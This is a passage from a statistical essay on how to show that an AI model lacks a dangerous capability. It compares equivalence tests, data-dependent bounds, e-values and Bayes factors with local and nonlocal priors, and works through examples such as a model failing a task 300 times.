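- A study should be large enough to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, for example an uplift ratio of 5 or more.
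- Corrections for testing many outcomes should be lenient, because strict ones can hide real risks, and researchers should publish both the raw and the corrected p-values.
- Researchers should follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test against limits that they set in advance and that matter for policy.
- National AI safety institutes should offer a secure system for registering such studies beforehand.

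The figure of 5 is only an example, given without argument. Anyone who thinks doubling the number of successful attackers would be serious should find it far too lenient.

A trial can have high power to detect a ratio of 5 but much lower power to show that the ratio is below 5. Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model, so a ratio of 5 would mean that 25% succeed with it. With about 80 people in each group, a trial has a 95% chance of finding a significant difference if the ratio is 5. If the model makes no difference, the same trial has only about a 70% chance of rejecting a ratio of 5 in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the model doubles the success rate, which is still well inside the margin, the chance is about 45%.

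A trial of this size can easily fail to show either a significant difference or equivalence. If two of the 80 people without the model succeed and seven of the 80 with it do, the difference is not significant (p is about 0.09), but the observed ratio of success rates is 3.5 and its upper confidence limit is above 10.

If the assumptions behind its power calculation hold, a significance test with 95% power at a ratio of 5 will miss such a ratio only 5% of the time, which is the same cap that the equivalence test offers. Those assumptions often fail. In the Active Site trial, the success rate without models was only about a third of what the investigators had planned for. If the success rate without the model in the invented trial is 1% instead of 5%, the power to detect a ratio of 5 falls from 95% to about 30%, and most trials of a model that dangerous would end in a non-significant result.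 An equivalence test would usually be inconclusive instead, because fewer successes widen the confidence interval.

A developer that states an uplift threshold has to compare that threshold with the upper end of its interval, not just with the observed ratio. Active Site's observed ratio was 0.79, well below 2, but its trial could not rule out a doubling.

### Margins chosen after the results

Some researchers set a margin only once they have a null result to defend. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) added an equivalence test after its main result came out null, with a margin of 0.0663, a quarter of the effect of an earlier revision. The paper discloses that the margin was chosen after the result was known, and it also reports two other margins and the smallest one at which the data would pass.

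Campbell and Gustafson consider an extreme case of this practice. An analyst calculates the 90% interval, finds that it runs from −0.2 to 0.5, and declares a margin of 0.51. If she always sets the margin this way, she claims equivalence every time, whatever the true effect, and the 5% cap no longer applies. In their simulations, false claims became more common the more closely the margin followed the data. They conclude that a valid test needs a margin independent of the data, and that writing it down in advance is just one way to guarantee this. The FDA's insulin margin, for example, was independent of the trial even though the manufacturer had never mentioned it.

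Campbell and Gustafson quote a European drug regulator's advice that companies may narrow a margin after seeing the data but not widen it. If a company planned for limits of 80% and 125% and its interval runs from 90% to 115%, it may claim that narrower range. If the interval runs from 75% to 120%, it may not move its lower limit to 75%. Campbell and Gustafson object that, under this rule, companies would do best to register the widest margin they can and narrow it once they have seen the data.

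Campbell and Gustafson also discuss an objection that the statistician Ng raised in 2003 to testing a long series of ever narrower margins and claiming the narrowest one that passes. Ng accepted that this does not raise the rate of false claims, because an effect beyond a wide margin is also beyond every narrower one, but he argued that the finding would be hard to repeat. The narrowest passing margin is the first study's upper bound. An identical second study confirms it only if the second study's bound is lower, which happens by chance about half the time.

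### Reporting the bound itself

Koobs and Koning argue that researchers should stop choosing margins and report the smallest one that the data support. They call this a data-dependent margin, and it is the same number as the upper confidence bound, 0.99% for the invented result. Its guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{true effect} < \text{data-dependent margin}) \geq 95\%$$

As with any confidence bound, the 95% refers to repeated studies.

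This result is compatible with Campbell and Gustafson's finding that such a procedure claims equivalence every time. Campbell and Gustafson look only at studies in which the true effect lies beyond the reported margin, and in all of those the claim is false. Koobs and Koning count how often such studies occur, which is at most 5% of the time. The word "equivalent" causes the problem because it adds a judgment that the data don't support. A tester who makes 50 attempts without a success can soundly report that the success rate is below 5.8%, but her data don't show that a rate below 5.8% is negligible.

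Koobs and Koning defend their proposal by what it allows a decision maker to conclude. Suppose that each possible decision *d* carries a loss *L*, and that the loss never falls as the true effect grows. Then

$$\Pr\big(L_{\text{true effect}}(d) \leq L_{\text{data-dependent margin}}(d)\big) \geq 95\%$$

The decision maker can calculate the loss as if the effect were equal to the reported margin, and the real loss will be no higher in at least 95% of studies. This is because the real loss can exceed the calculated one only if the true effect exceeds the margin, which happens in at most 5% of studies. The bound holds for every decision at once, including one that the decision maker picks after seeing the data.

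With a bound of 0.99%, a company that lets attackers make 1,000 attempts should plan for up to 9.9 successes on average, or up to 0.5 if its safeguards stop them after 50 attempts. Knowing only that the model "passed at 1%" would give almost the same numbers, because the bound is just below the margin. If the tester had made 3,000 clean attempts, the bound would be 0.1% and the company could plan for up to one success in 1,000 attempts on average, but the reported result of the 1% test would still be only "passed".

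Koobs and Koning show that a test against a fixed margin is enough when the loss depends only on whether the effect is above or below that margin. They think such cases are rare, since people would find margins easier to choose if real decisions depended on a single number. This inference is weaker than their mathematics, because people may also struggle to choose a margin when they disagree about the harm, and then they will disagree about the loss function too. A fixed margin is also useful when the company testing the model wants to release it, because the company then commits beforehand to what would count as failing. If the company reports only a bound, it can decide afterwards that the bound is low enough, unless it has announced in advance which safeguards it will apply at which bounds.

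Several AI papers from 2026 already report such bounds, under different names. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked language models whether someone had altered their internal computations. Ferrara scored the answers on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect detection 100%, and found that any departure from guessing was smaller than 0.15 percentage points. The paper presents this as an equivalence test that needs no choice of margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) more cautiously calls its figures "exclusion bounds". One of its experiments, with a sample of 33, excludes only effects beyond 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats it as inconclusive. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) sets a margin of 0.02 for its verdicts but also gives the smallest margin that would pass, so that readers can apply a different one. Campbell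 and Gustafson would probably accept reporting bounds in this way, since they advise studies without a margin to report the confidence interval, although they consider that less formal than a test.

### Browsing the curve

A bound depends on the confidence level as well as the data. For 300 failures, it is 0.99% at 95% confidence, 0.76% at 90% and 0.54% at 80%. Koobs and Koning call the bounds at all confidence levels an equivalence curve. The guarantee holds only if a company picked the confidence level before seeing the data, so a company that looks along the curve and quotes the point that suits its purpose loses the guarantee.

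Suppose the true success rate is exactly 1% and the tester wants to claim it is below 1%. In 4.9% of tests she sees no successes and makes the claim at 95% confidence. In another 14.9% she sees one success, which supports the claim at 80% confidence but not at 95%, so she makes it at 80%. Each level would be valid if she always used it. To judge the mixture, Koobs and Koning count each false claim as 1 divided by the error rate she attached to it. A false claim at 95% confidence counts as 1/0.05, or 20, and one at 80% counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The average over all tests must not exceed 1, but hers is 0.049 × 20 + 0.149 × 5, or about 1.7.

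They repair the curve with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that the analyst calculates from the data. If the hypothesis under test is true, the e-value averages at most 1 over repeated studies, so it can reach 20 in at most 5% of them, since otherwise its average would be above 1. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. An ordinary test at the 5% level is a crude e-value, equal to 20 if the test rejects the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't.

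The tester can build a more informative Bayes factor for the 300 attempts. Before the test, she names a success rate that she would expect from a harmless model, say 0.1%. Afterwards, she divides the probability of the data at that rate by their probability at the margin. For 300 failures and a margin of 1%, this is 74% divided by 4.9%, or about 15. A clean record favoured the safer model by the same factor in the previous section.

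Claiming a rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes an e-value of 20, so 15 is not enough. She repeats the calculation for other margins. Her 95% bound is the smallest margin at which the e-value reaches 20, and her 80% bound is the smallest at which it reaches 5. Koobs and Koning prove that a curve of bounds built this way remains valid, in the averaged sense above, however she chooses the confidence level.

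| Confidence | Ordinary bound after 300 failures | Bound from e-values |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.52% | 1.62% |
| 95% | 0.99% | 1.09% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 0.86% |
| 80% | 0.54% | 0.63% |

Freedom to browse raises her bound by about a tenth of a percentage point here, an amount that depends on the rate she named beforehand. If she had named zero, the two columns would be identical, but a single success would have made every e-value zero and left her with no bound. Because she named 0.1%, one success in 300 attempts would still give her a 95% bound of about 2.1%, compared with an ordinary bound of 1.57%.

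E-values are also easy to combine. If two laboratories independently see 300 failures each, they can multiply their e-values against a rate of 1% and get about 228, which is enough to reject that rate at the 0.5% level. When two analyses use the same data, researchers can average the e-values instead. Koobs and Koning also extend the method to tests without a fixed number of attempts. If a tester saw one success in 299 attempts and continued to 473, she would break the 5% cap of an ordinary margin test, but e-values designed for this purpose would let her continue without losing her guarantee.

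## The case for Bayes factors with exactly zero as the null

An equivalence test requires a margin, and there is no agreed margin for dangerous capabilities. Supporters of Bayes factors think an analyst can often avoid choosing one by taking an effect of exactly zero as the null hypothesis. She then only has to state which effects to expect if the capability is present. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, argues that researchers usually find this easier than setting a margin. An earlier experiment can show roughly how large an effect to expect, but it seldom shows how small an effect must be before it stops mattering.

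### Evidence for either side

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, developed the method in the 1930s as an alternative to p-values. He wanted a method that could use data to show that a scientific law is highly probable, including a law that some effect is zero. If an analyst spreads her prior probability smoothly over all possible effects, each value has zero probability, and no data can raise it. Jeffreys therefore put a lump of probability on exactly zero and spread the rest over the other values. The size of the lump sets the prior odds but does not affect the Bayes factor.

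*How Bayes factors change scientific practice* (Dienes, 2016) argues for Bayes factors mainly on the grounds that they can support the null hypothesis as strongly as the alternative. By a convention from Jeffreys, a BF01 above 3 is substantial evidence for the null, one below 1/3 is substantial evidence for the alternative, and anything in between is weak. (Dienes uses the inverse ratio.) As a warning about p-values, Dienes cites the drug paroxetine. Researchers first declared that it did not add to suicide risk in children because the increase they saw was not significant, but later work showed that the risk was real.

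A p-value does not show whether a null result is informative. In one of Dienes' examples, a theory predicts a difference of anywhere from 0 to 20 points, and the observed difference is 1 point. If the standard error is 10, the p-value is above 0.9 but BF01 is only 1.6. If the standard error is 1, the p-value falls to 0.32 and BF01 rises to nearly 6. The p-value is larger in the first case because the study is less precise, which also makes its evidence for absence weaker.

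High power doesn't guarantee an informative result either. Dienes describes a psychology experiment in which people made 4.8 percentage points more errors under one condition than another. A replication had well over 95% power to detect a difference that large. It found a difference of 1.4 points, which was not significant, and the Bayes factor was about 1.3, so the data hardly distinguished between the two hypotheses. The original experiment had also found a 37-millisecond delay in people's reactions. The replication's 22 participants showed a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, and the Bayes factor for that result was about 5 in favour of no effect.

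Dienes also stresses that only the prior under the alternative enters the Bayes factor, not anyone's prior odds. A company and its critics can therefore disagree about how likely the danger is and still agree on the evidence, as long as they agree on what the danger would look like in the data.

### Choosing the prior under the alternative

Statisticians call the weighted average of likelihoods in the denominator of BF01 the marginal likelihood:

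$$\Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{alternative}) = \int \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{effect}) \times \text{prior}(\text{effect}) \; d(\text{effect})$$

Effects that fit the data badly pull the average down. The invented model failed a dangerous task 300 times. If the alternative is a success rate of exactly 1%, the probability of 300 failures is 4.9%, and BF01 is about 20. If the alternative instead gives equal weight to rates of 1% and 50%, the average halves, because a rate of 50% has practically no chance of producing 300 failures. Adding the 50% rate therefore doubles the evidence for absence, to a BF01 of about 41, without any new data.

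Many psychologists avoid the choice by using a default. For a comparison of two averages, the usual default is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. It peaks at zero, and half of its probability lies within 0.707 standard deviations of zero. The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who have done much to popularise Bayes factors, have promoted such defaults as a common starting point.

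Dienes prefers a prior that comes from what the theory under test predicts, since "there is no default theory in science". He recommends three shapes:

- A uniform distribution suits a case where something limits the effect. Imagining a golf swing for a week is unlikely to help more than practising it, so the measured benefit of practice can serve as the upper limit.
- A normal distribution suits a case where a similar experiment has shown roughly what to expect. Its average is the earlier effect, and its standard deviation is half of that.
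- A half-normal distribution has its peak at zero and covers only effects in the predicted direction. Its standard deviation is the expected effect.

A half-normal prior gives the most weight to small effects, which makes the alternative hard to distinguish from zero. Clear evidence for absence under this prior is therefore more convincing.

In the Active Site trial, for example, the investigators had planned for an uplift ratio of about 2.15 on the core laboratory sequence. A half-normal prior on the logarithm of the ratio, scaled to that expectation, gives a BF01 of about 2. This calculation uses a normal approximation, which is rough with only nine successes. By Jeffreys' convention, the result is weak evidence for the null, which is consistent with the trial's wide confidence interval. But with a prior scaled to a twentyfold increase, BF01 would have been above 6, and the analyst could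 have reported substantial evidence that the models made no difference.

### How fast evidence for zero accumulates

The role of the prior is easiest to see when the observed effect is the average of *n* normally distributed measurements with standard deviation σ. Suppose the prior for the true effect under the alternative is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

If the true effect is exactly zero, the observed average varies around zero with variance σ²/*n*. If the capability is present, the true effect varies too, so the variance of the average is σ²/*n* + τ². Both hypotheses thus predict a normal curve with its centre at zero, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the observed average. Write *z* for that average in standard errors, and *g* for *n*τ²/σ², which is the number of measurements multiplied by the prior variance and divided by the data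 variance. The ratio simplifies to

$$\text{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{1+g}\;\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

The square root appears because the alternative's curve is wider than the null's by a factor of √(1 + *g*) and therefore lower at its peak by the same factor. The exponential term reduces the evidence for zero as the observed average moves away from zero.

The strongest evidence for absence comes from an observed average of exactly zero. Then *z* is 0 and BF01 is √(1 + *g*), so the evidence grows only as the square root of the number of measurements. With τ equal to σ, 100 measurements give at most about 10 to 1 in favour of zero, and reaching 100 to 1 takes about 10,000 measurements. Evidence against a false null hypothesis grows much faster. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, 100 measurements typically give a *z* of 5, which makes the Bayes factor about 24,000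 to 1 against zero.

Evidence for zero accumulates slowly because the prior under the alternative includes effects very close to zero, which predict a null result almost as well as zero does. Nonlocal priors, whose density falls to zero at the null value, help this evidence accumulate faster.

### The Jeffreys-Lindley effect

With a large enough sample, a Bayes factor can strongly favor the null hypothesis even when a significance test rejects it on the same data.

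| *g* | BF01 at *z* = 0 | BF01 at *z* = 1.96 (p = 0.05) | BF01 at *z* = 3 (p = 0.003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 99 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 9,999 | 100 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| 999,999 | 1,000 | 146 | 11 |

Every result in the middle column has a p-value of 0.05. When τ equals σ, *g* is the number of measurements. A result from about 100 measurements then supports the two hypotheses almost equally, while one with the same p-value from about 10,000 favours an effect of zero by nearly 15 to 1. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) reports that Jeffreys had noticed the discrepancy in 1939 but thought it would rarely matter in practice. Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 that it could be arbitrarily large and called it a paradox.

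This happens because *z* measures the observed effect in standard errors, which shrink as the sample grows. A *z* of 1.96 means an observed effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 100 measurements, but only 0.02 with 10,000. An alternative that allows for effects of around one standard deviation predicts such a small observed effect very badly. The hypothesis of zero effect also predicts it rather badly, but less so.

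A Bayes factor can therefore favour zero even if a specific effect fits the data much better. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) gives an example in which 524 of 985 outcomes are of one kind. With a uniform prior over all possible rates, the Bayes factor favours a rate of exactly 50% by about 3.3 to 1. But the data are more than 3 times as likely under any single rate from about 51% to 55% as under 50%. The uniform prior also includes rates such as 10% and 90%, which the data rule out, and these lower the average likelihood.

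*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) discusses a more extreme case, from an experiment on psychokinesis. A person tried to influence a random generator by thought, and 52,263,470 of 104,490,000 outcomes, or about 50.018%, went the intended way. The p-value is 0.0003. With a standard prior that covers every rate from 0 to 100%, the Bayes factor is about 19 to 1 in favour of exactly 50%. But that prior includes rates such as 70%, which even a believer in psychokinesis would hardly have predicted. With a normal prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, the Bayes factor is about 63 to 1 against exactly 50%. Neither figure settles whether psychokinesis exists, since a slight bias in the machine would produce the same data.

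Ormerod and colleagues reply to Lindley that nobody can hold a p-value fixed while the sample grows. An effect that gives a *z* of 1.96 with 100 measurements gives one of about 19.6 with 10,000, and both methods then reject zero overwhelmingly. But the conflict persists if the true effect is exactly zero, because a significance test at the 5% level still rejects zero in one study out of 20, however large the study. In nearly all of those cases, the Bayes factor from a large study correctly favours zero.

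Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the conflict between the p-value and the Bayes factor to using exactly zero as a stand-in for a small range of acceptable values. On this reading, the p-value shows that the effect is probably not zero, while the Bayes factor shows that zero describes the data better than the large effects in the alternative do. This is reassuring if an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is harmless. But if only 0.1% of people complete a dangerous task unaided, an effect of that size would raise the success rate to about 0.16%, or 1.6 times the unaided rate, and the Bayes factor could still favor "no effect" by 15 to 1.

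### Bartlett's point about wide priors

Since *g* contains the prior variance as well as the number of measurements, widening the prior moves BF01 down the same columns of the table. Making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as collecting 100 times as much data with the same *z*. By widening the prior enough, an analyst can make BF01 favour zero as strongly as they like, whatever the data. The statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed this out within months of Lindley's paper, which had left the width of the prior out of the formula.

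Supporters see some virtue in the average because it penalises a vague hypothesis, one compatible with almost any result, in the spirit of Ockham's razor. But Cousins observes that the penalty depends directly on the width of the prior, however much data there is. This surprises people who know Bayesian methods from estimating effects, where the prior matters less and less as data accumulate. It also undermines the idea that the Bayes factor is objective because all subjective judgment is confined to the prior odds.

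An analyst who wants to express complete ignorance might use a flat prior that extends to infinity in both directions. Such a prior has no definite height, so the Bayes factor has no definite value. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) takes the main lesson of the paradox to be that these priors are unfit for testing point nulls. Ormerod and colleagues try to rescue them by letting the priors under both hypotheses widen together, at rates that make the troublesome terms cancel. In the normal case the result is approximately

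$$\text{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{n}\;\exp(-z^2/2)$$

The formula no longer includes the prior width, so Bartlett's problem doesn't arise, but it still includes the square root of *n*, so the Jeffreys-Lindley effect remains. The analyst also can no longer specify what she would expect from a dangerous model.

### A prior for 300 failures

The Beta(1, *b*) distribution is a convenient prior for a success rate θ, which must lie between 0 and 100%. Its density is *b*(1 − θ)^(*b* − 1), and its mean is 1/(1 + *b*). The prior is uniform when *b* = 1 and becomes more concentrated near zero as *b* increases.

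The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − θ) to the power of *n*, so the marginal likelihood is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^n \, b\,(1-\theta)^{b-1}\, d\theta = \frac{b}{n+b}$$

If the rate is exactly zero, the model is certain to fail every time, so the probability of the data is 1. Dividing 1 by the marginal likelihood gives

$$\text{BF}_{01} = 1 + \frac{n}{b}$$

| Prior under the alternative | Average success rate | BF01 after 20 failures | BF01 after 300 failures | Failures needed for 20 to 1 |
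|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 21 | 301 | 19 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1,881 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 1.02 | 1.3 | 18,981 |

The 300 failures are overwhelming evidence for a rate of zero under the uniform prior, modest evidence if capable models succeed about 1% of the time, and almost no evidence if they succeed about 0.1% of the time. Bartlett's point applies here too. If *b* falls below 1, the prior puts more weight on success rates near 100%, and at *b* = 0.01 the Bayes factor is 30,001.

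The evidence from a clean record now grows in proportion to the number of attempts, because the range of success rates that fit the record shrinks at that rate. The standard error of an average shrinks only with the square root of that number. A point null at the edge of the possible range is therefore easier to support, but it is also easier to refute, because a single success brings BF01 to zero under every one of these priors.

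The hardest case for supporters is a small test with a uniform prior. After only 20 clean attempts, BF01 is 21, which would count as strong evidence under many guidelines. Yet the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 13.9%, so the data are still compatible with a model that succeeds once in ten attempts. Even under the uniform prior, if the capability is present at all, the posterior probability that the success rate is above 1% is 81%.

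The two results are compatible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) distinguishes evidence for an exactly zero effect from evidence for a negligible one. The 20 failures support only the first claim. They fit a rate of zero much better than a typical rate between 0 and 100%. With even prior odds, the probability of exactly zero rises to about 95%. Someone who had thought an exact zero only 10% likely would now consider it 70% likely, and would still put the chance that the rate is above 1% at about one in four.

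A supporter would answer that the uniform prior is wrong. Nobody who fears a dangerous capability thinks that a capable model is as likely to succeed 90% of the time as 1% of the time. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, the 20 failures give a Bayes factor of 1.2, so the analyst would report that her test was too small to show whether the capability is absent. She would conclude the same from an equivalence test with a margin of 1%.

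This is a good answer, but it means that only the choice of prior protects against small tests. Dienes argues that researchers may stop collecting data as soon as the Bayes factor passes 3 in either direction. With a uniform prior, a tester could stop after the model fails its first three attempts, at a BF01 of 4. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all three in 73% of tests. A company that wants to report absence thus has an incentive to claim ignorance and choose the uniform prior, much as a company facing an equivalence test has an incentive to choose a wide margin.

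### Is any effect exactly zero?

Many statisticians think that testing an effect of exactly zero is pointless, because real effects always differ from zero in some decimal place. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes this objection in Replication Index's *Bayes-Factors in Favor of the Nil-Hypothesis are Meaningless*. In his example, two groups of 30 people have an observed difference of 0.05 standard deviations. The default Cauchy prior gives a BF01 of about 3.7, which counts as substantial evidence for no difference. But his 95% confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.45, and he asks how such an imprecise study can show that the true difference is zero. His interval is if anything too narrow, because the standard error with groups of this size is about 0.26, not the 0.2 he uses.

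Schimmack is right that the study cannot exclude effects people would care about, but the example does not support his conclusion that Bayes factors for a point null are meaningless. The Bayes factor of 3.7 compares zero with a prior that puts half its weight on differences above 0.707 standard deviations, and zero predicts the data better than that prior does. An analyst who expected differences of around 0.2 and used a normal prior of that width would get a BF01 of about 1.3 and would agree with Schimmack that the study is uninformative.

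Supporters also reply that nobody needs to believe the effect is exactly zero, because the point null is a convenient approximation to a narrow range around zero. Cousins adds that physicists sometimes do believe in an exact zero, or in a value too close to zero for any instrument to tell apart, as when an established theory forbids a certain particle decay. Such cases are rare with dangerous capabilities. A language model picks each word at random from weighted candidates, so it would probably produce a correct answer eventually, even if only once in trillions of attempts. In a trial with people, it would be strange if access to a chatbot changed nobody's result.

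We can calculate how well the point null approximates a peri-null hypothesis, which replaces the point with a narrow distribution around it. In the normal case with τ equal to σ, let the peri-null have a standard deviation of 0.05σ and the observed average be exactly zero.

| Measurements | BF01 for the point null | BF01 for the peri-null |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20.0 |

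With 100 measurements, the peri-null is half a standard error wide, and choosing it over the point null makes almost no difference. With 10,000, it is five standard errors wide, and the point null greatly overstates the evidence. In this example, the Bayes factor for the peri-null can never exceed 20, the ratio of the two priors' widths. Once the data have established the true effect precisely, both hypotheses predict further data equally well, so more measurements add no evidence for either. Anyone who shares Jeffreys' aim of making a law ever more probable will dislike this limit. It is less of a problem for a safety claim, because the extra evidence for the point null concerns effects too small to matter. An interval null avoids the limit because the two hypotheses don't overlap.

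The same substitution works for counts. Suppose the peri-null is a Beta(1, 9,999) prior, with an average success rate of 1 in 10,000, and the alternative is Beta(1, 99). After 300 failures, BF01 is 3.9, compared with 4.0 for the point null. If the model succeeds once in 300 attempts, BF01 for the point null drops to zero, but the evidence against the peri-null is only about 6.6 to 1. A tester who suspects that an automatic grader sometimes marks a failure as a success has a strong reason to prefer the peri-null.

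### Whose expectations does a default prior describe?

The other common objection is that the default priors can describe an alternative nobody holds, in which case nobody needs to know whether zero predicted the data better. An analyst who used the default Cauchy prior for the Active Site trial would put half the prior weight on shifts of more than 17.6 percentage points in either direction. Only 6.6% of people succeeded without models, so a fall of that size is impossible, and a rise of that size would mean an uplift ratio of at least 3.7. Hoijtink (2022), in *Prior sensitivity of null hypothesis Bayesian testing*, finds that point-null Bayes factors depend on the prior scale and that the recommended default scales lead to unpredictable error rates.

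Wagenmakers and two colleagues defend the default Cauchy prior in Bayesian Spectacles' *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated*. If a critic thinks differences above 0.707 standard deviations are unrealistic, cutting them off removes half of the prior and doubles the height of the rest. The marginal likelihood can then at most double, so the Bayes factor changes by a factor of 2 or less. In a real data set with a small observed difference, they found that it changed by a factor of 1.997.

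Their arithmetic is correct, but the limit of 2 depends on where the critic cuts the default distribution. If she expects a dangerous effect to be below 0.1 standard deviations, she keeps only about 9% of that distribution, and the Bayes factor can change by a factor of 11. A default BF01 of 10 for absence could then fall to slightly below 1. The choice between reasonable priors may matter little in psychology, where effects of half a standard deviation are common, but it matters much more when people fear rare successes.

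Dienes notes that even Rouder and colleagues, who support default priors, recommend using knowledge of the subject to set the prior where researchers have any. For a capability test, that knowledge could come from a comparable earlier model. If that model succeeded in 2% of attempts, a Beta(1, 49) prior has the same average, and 300 failures give a BF01 of about 7.

Where no such figure exists, an analyst can report the Bayes factor for every prior scale instead of choosing one. *On Bayes factor functions* (Johnson, 2025) develops this approach. For the 300 failures, the function is 1 + 300/*b*. It exceeds 3 when the average success rate under the alternative is above about 0.7%, and 20 when that average is above about 6%. The result is therefore strong evidence for a rate of zero if a reader expects capable models to succeed 10% of the time, but almost no evidence if she expects them to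 succeed 0.1% of the time.

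## Nonlocal priors and faster evidence for the null

With a local prior, the evidence for an effect of exactly zero grows at best as the square root of the number of measurements. Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, argue that this often makes it impossible to get strong evidence for a true null hypothesis, even in fairly large studies. They instead propose nonlocal priors, whose density falls to zero at the null value. A null result is then much stronger evidence for the null, but the analyst has to decide how large a dangerous effect would be.

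### Why a local prior is slow

A local prior gives weight to effects very close to zero, so a null result also gives the alternative some support. By contrast, evidence against a false null hypothesis grows exponentially, because each new measurement multiplies it by a roughly constant factor on average.

In 2013, the statistician Valen Johnson calculated that if the observed average is exactly zero, three default Bayes factors need about 1,250, 1,700 and 2,500 measurements to favour zero by 50 to 1. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) concludes that many Bayesian tests are only marginally better than significance tests at summarising evidence for the null hypothesis.

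*Bayesian designs of phase II oncology trials to select maximum effective dose* points out that a cancer trial designed around a local prior cannot stop early when the null hypothesis is true, so patients keep receiving a drug that doesn't work. In a capability test, the same delay means extra attempts or participants.

### Moment and inverse-moment priors

Johnson and Rossell proposed two families of nonlocal prior. To get a moment prior, the analyst takes a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ and multiplies its density by θ²/τ², where θ is the effect:

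$$p(\theta) = \frac{\theta^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau^3}\exp\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The prior density is zero at θ = 0 and peaks at ±√2 τ. If only increases matter, the analyst keeps the positive half and doubles it.

The density of an inverse-moment prior is

$$p(\theta) = \frac{\kappa^{\nu/2}}{\Gamma(\nu/2)}\,|\theta|^{-(\nu+1)}\exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{\theta^2}\right)$$

Here κ sets the scale, ν sets how tightly the prior clusters around its peaks, and the gamma function Γ makes the total probability 1. The prior peaks at ±√(2κ/(ν + 1)). Near zero, the exponential term is so small that this prior gives tiny effects far less weight than a moment prior does.

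If the null hypothesis is true and *n* is the number of measurements, BF01 typically grows in proportion to

- √*n* with a local prior,
- *n*^(3/2) with a moment prior,
- exp(*c*√*n*), for some constant *c*, with an inverse-moment prior.

The second rate follows from the moment prior's low density near zero. After *n* measurements, a null result fits only effects within roughly 1/√*n* of zero. In that range, the prior's density is roughly proportional to θ², so it averages about 1/*n*. Multiplying the width by the density gives a prior weight of about 1/*n*^(3/2). If the null hypothesis is false, the evidence against it grows exponentially with *n* under all three priors.

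### The calculation for a null result

For normally distributed data, *g* is the number of measurements times the prior variance, divided by the data variance, and *z* is the observed average in standard errors. With a local normal prior, BF01 is √(1 + *g*) when *z* is 0.

A moment prior is a normal prior multiplied by θ²/τ². Its marginal likelihood is therefore the one for the normal prior, multiplied by the average of θ²/τ² under that prior's posterior distribution. If the observed average is exactly zero, this posterior has mean zero and variance τ²/(1 + *g*), so the extra factor is 1/(1 + *g*). The marginal likelihood of the alternative shrinks by that factor, and the evidence for zero rises accordingly:

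$$\text{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{1+g}\times(1+g) = (1+g)^{3/2}$$

With *g* = 99, a moment prior gives 1,000 to 1 in favour of zero and the normal prior gives 10 to 1. This comparison overstates the moment prior's advantage, because the moment prior is more spread out at the same τ. The average of θ² is 3τ² under the moment prior and τ² under the normal prior. Shrinking the moment prior until the two averages match reduces *g* to 33 and BF01 to about 198, which is still about 20 times the normal prior's 10.

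For other values of *z*, the Bayes factor with a moment prior is

$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{(1+g)^{3/2}}{1+q}\,e^{-q/2}, \qquad q = \frac{g}{1+g}\,z^2$$

The table uses the matched priors, with 99 measurements and τ equal to σ for the normal prior.

| Observed effect, in standard deviations | *z* | BF01, local normal prior | BF01, moment prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 198 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 6.1 | 62 |
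| 0.20 | 2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The moment prior gives more support to zero in every row, including the last, where both Bayes factors favour the alternative.

Inverse-moment priors can give even stronger evidence for the null. With ν = 1, peaks at half a standard deviation and an observed average of zero, BF01 is exp(0.5√(2*n*)). After 100 measurements that is about 1,200, compared with 50 for a moment prior with the same peaks. Some of the difference comes from the inverse-moment prior's tails, which are as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's when ν = 1. The prior therefore puts a lot of weight on very large effects, which a null result easily refutes.

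### Sample sizes and the price of speed

In *Efficient Alternatives for Bayesian Hypothesis Tests in Psychology*, Pramanik and Johnson (2022) argued for nonlocal priors to psychologists, many of whom had adopted Bayes factors to support null results. They called it ironic that the default Bayes factors prevent strong support for the null.

Their software package, *Non-Local Alternative Priors in Psychology* (2022), offers two replacements, the moment prior and a composite alternative that puts half its weight on each of two effects of the same size in opposite directions. Researchers can use either to compare one average with zero or two averages with each other, and can fix the sample size beforehand or test as the data come in. According to Pramanik and Johnson's *Supplementary Material* (2021), the one-sample and two-sample tests perform similarly.

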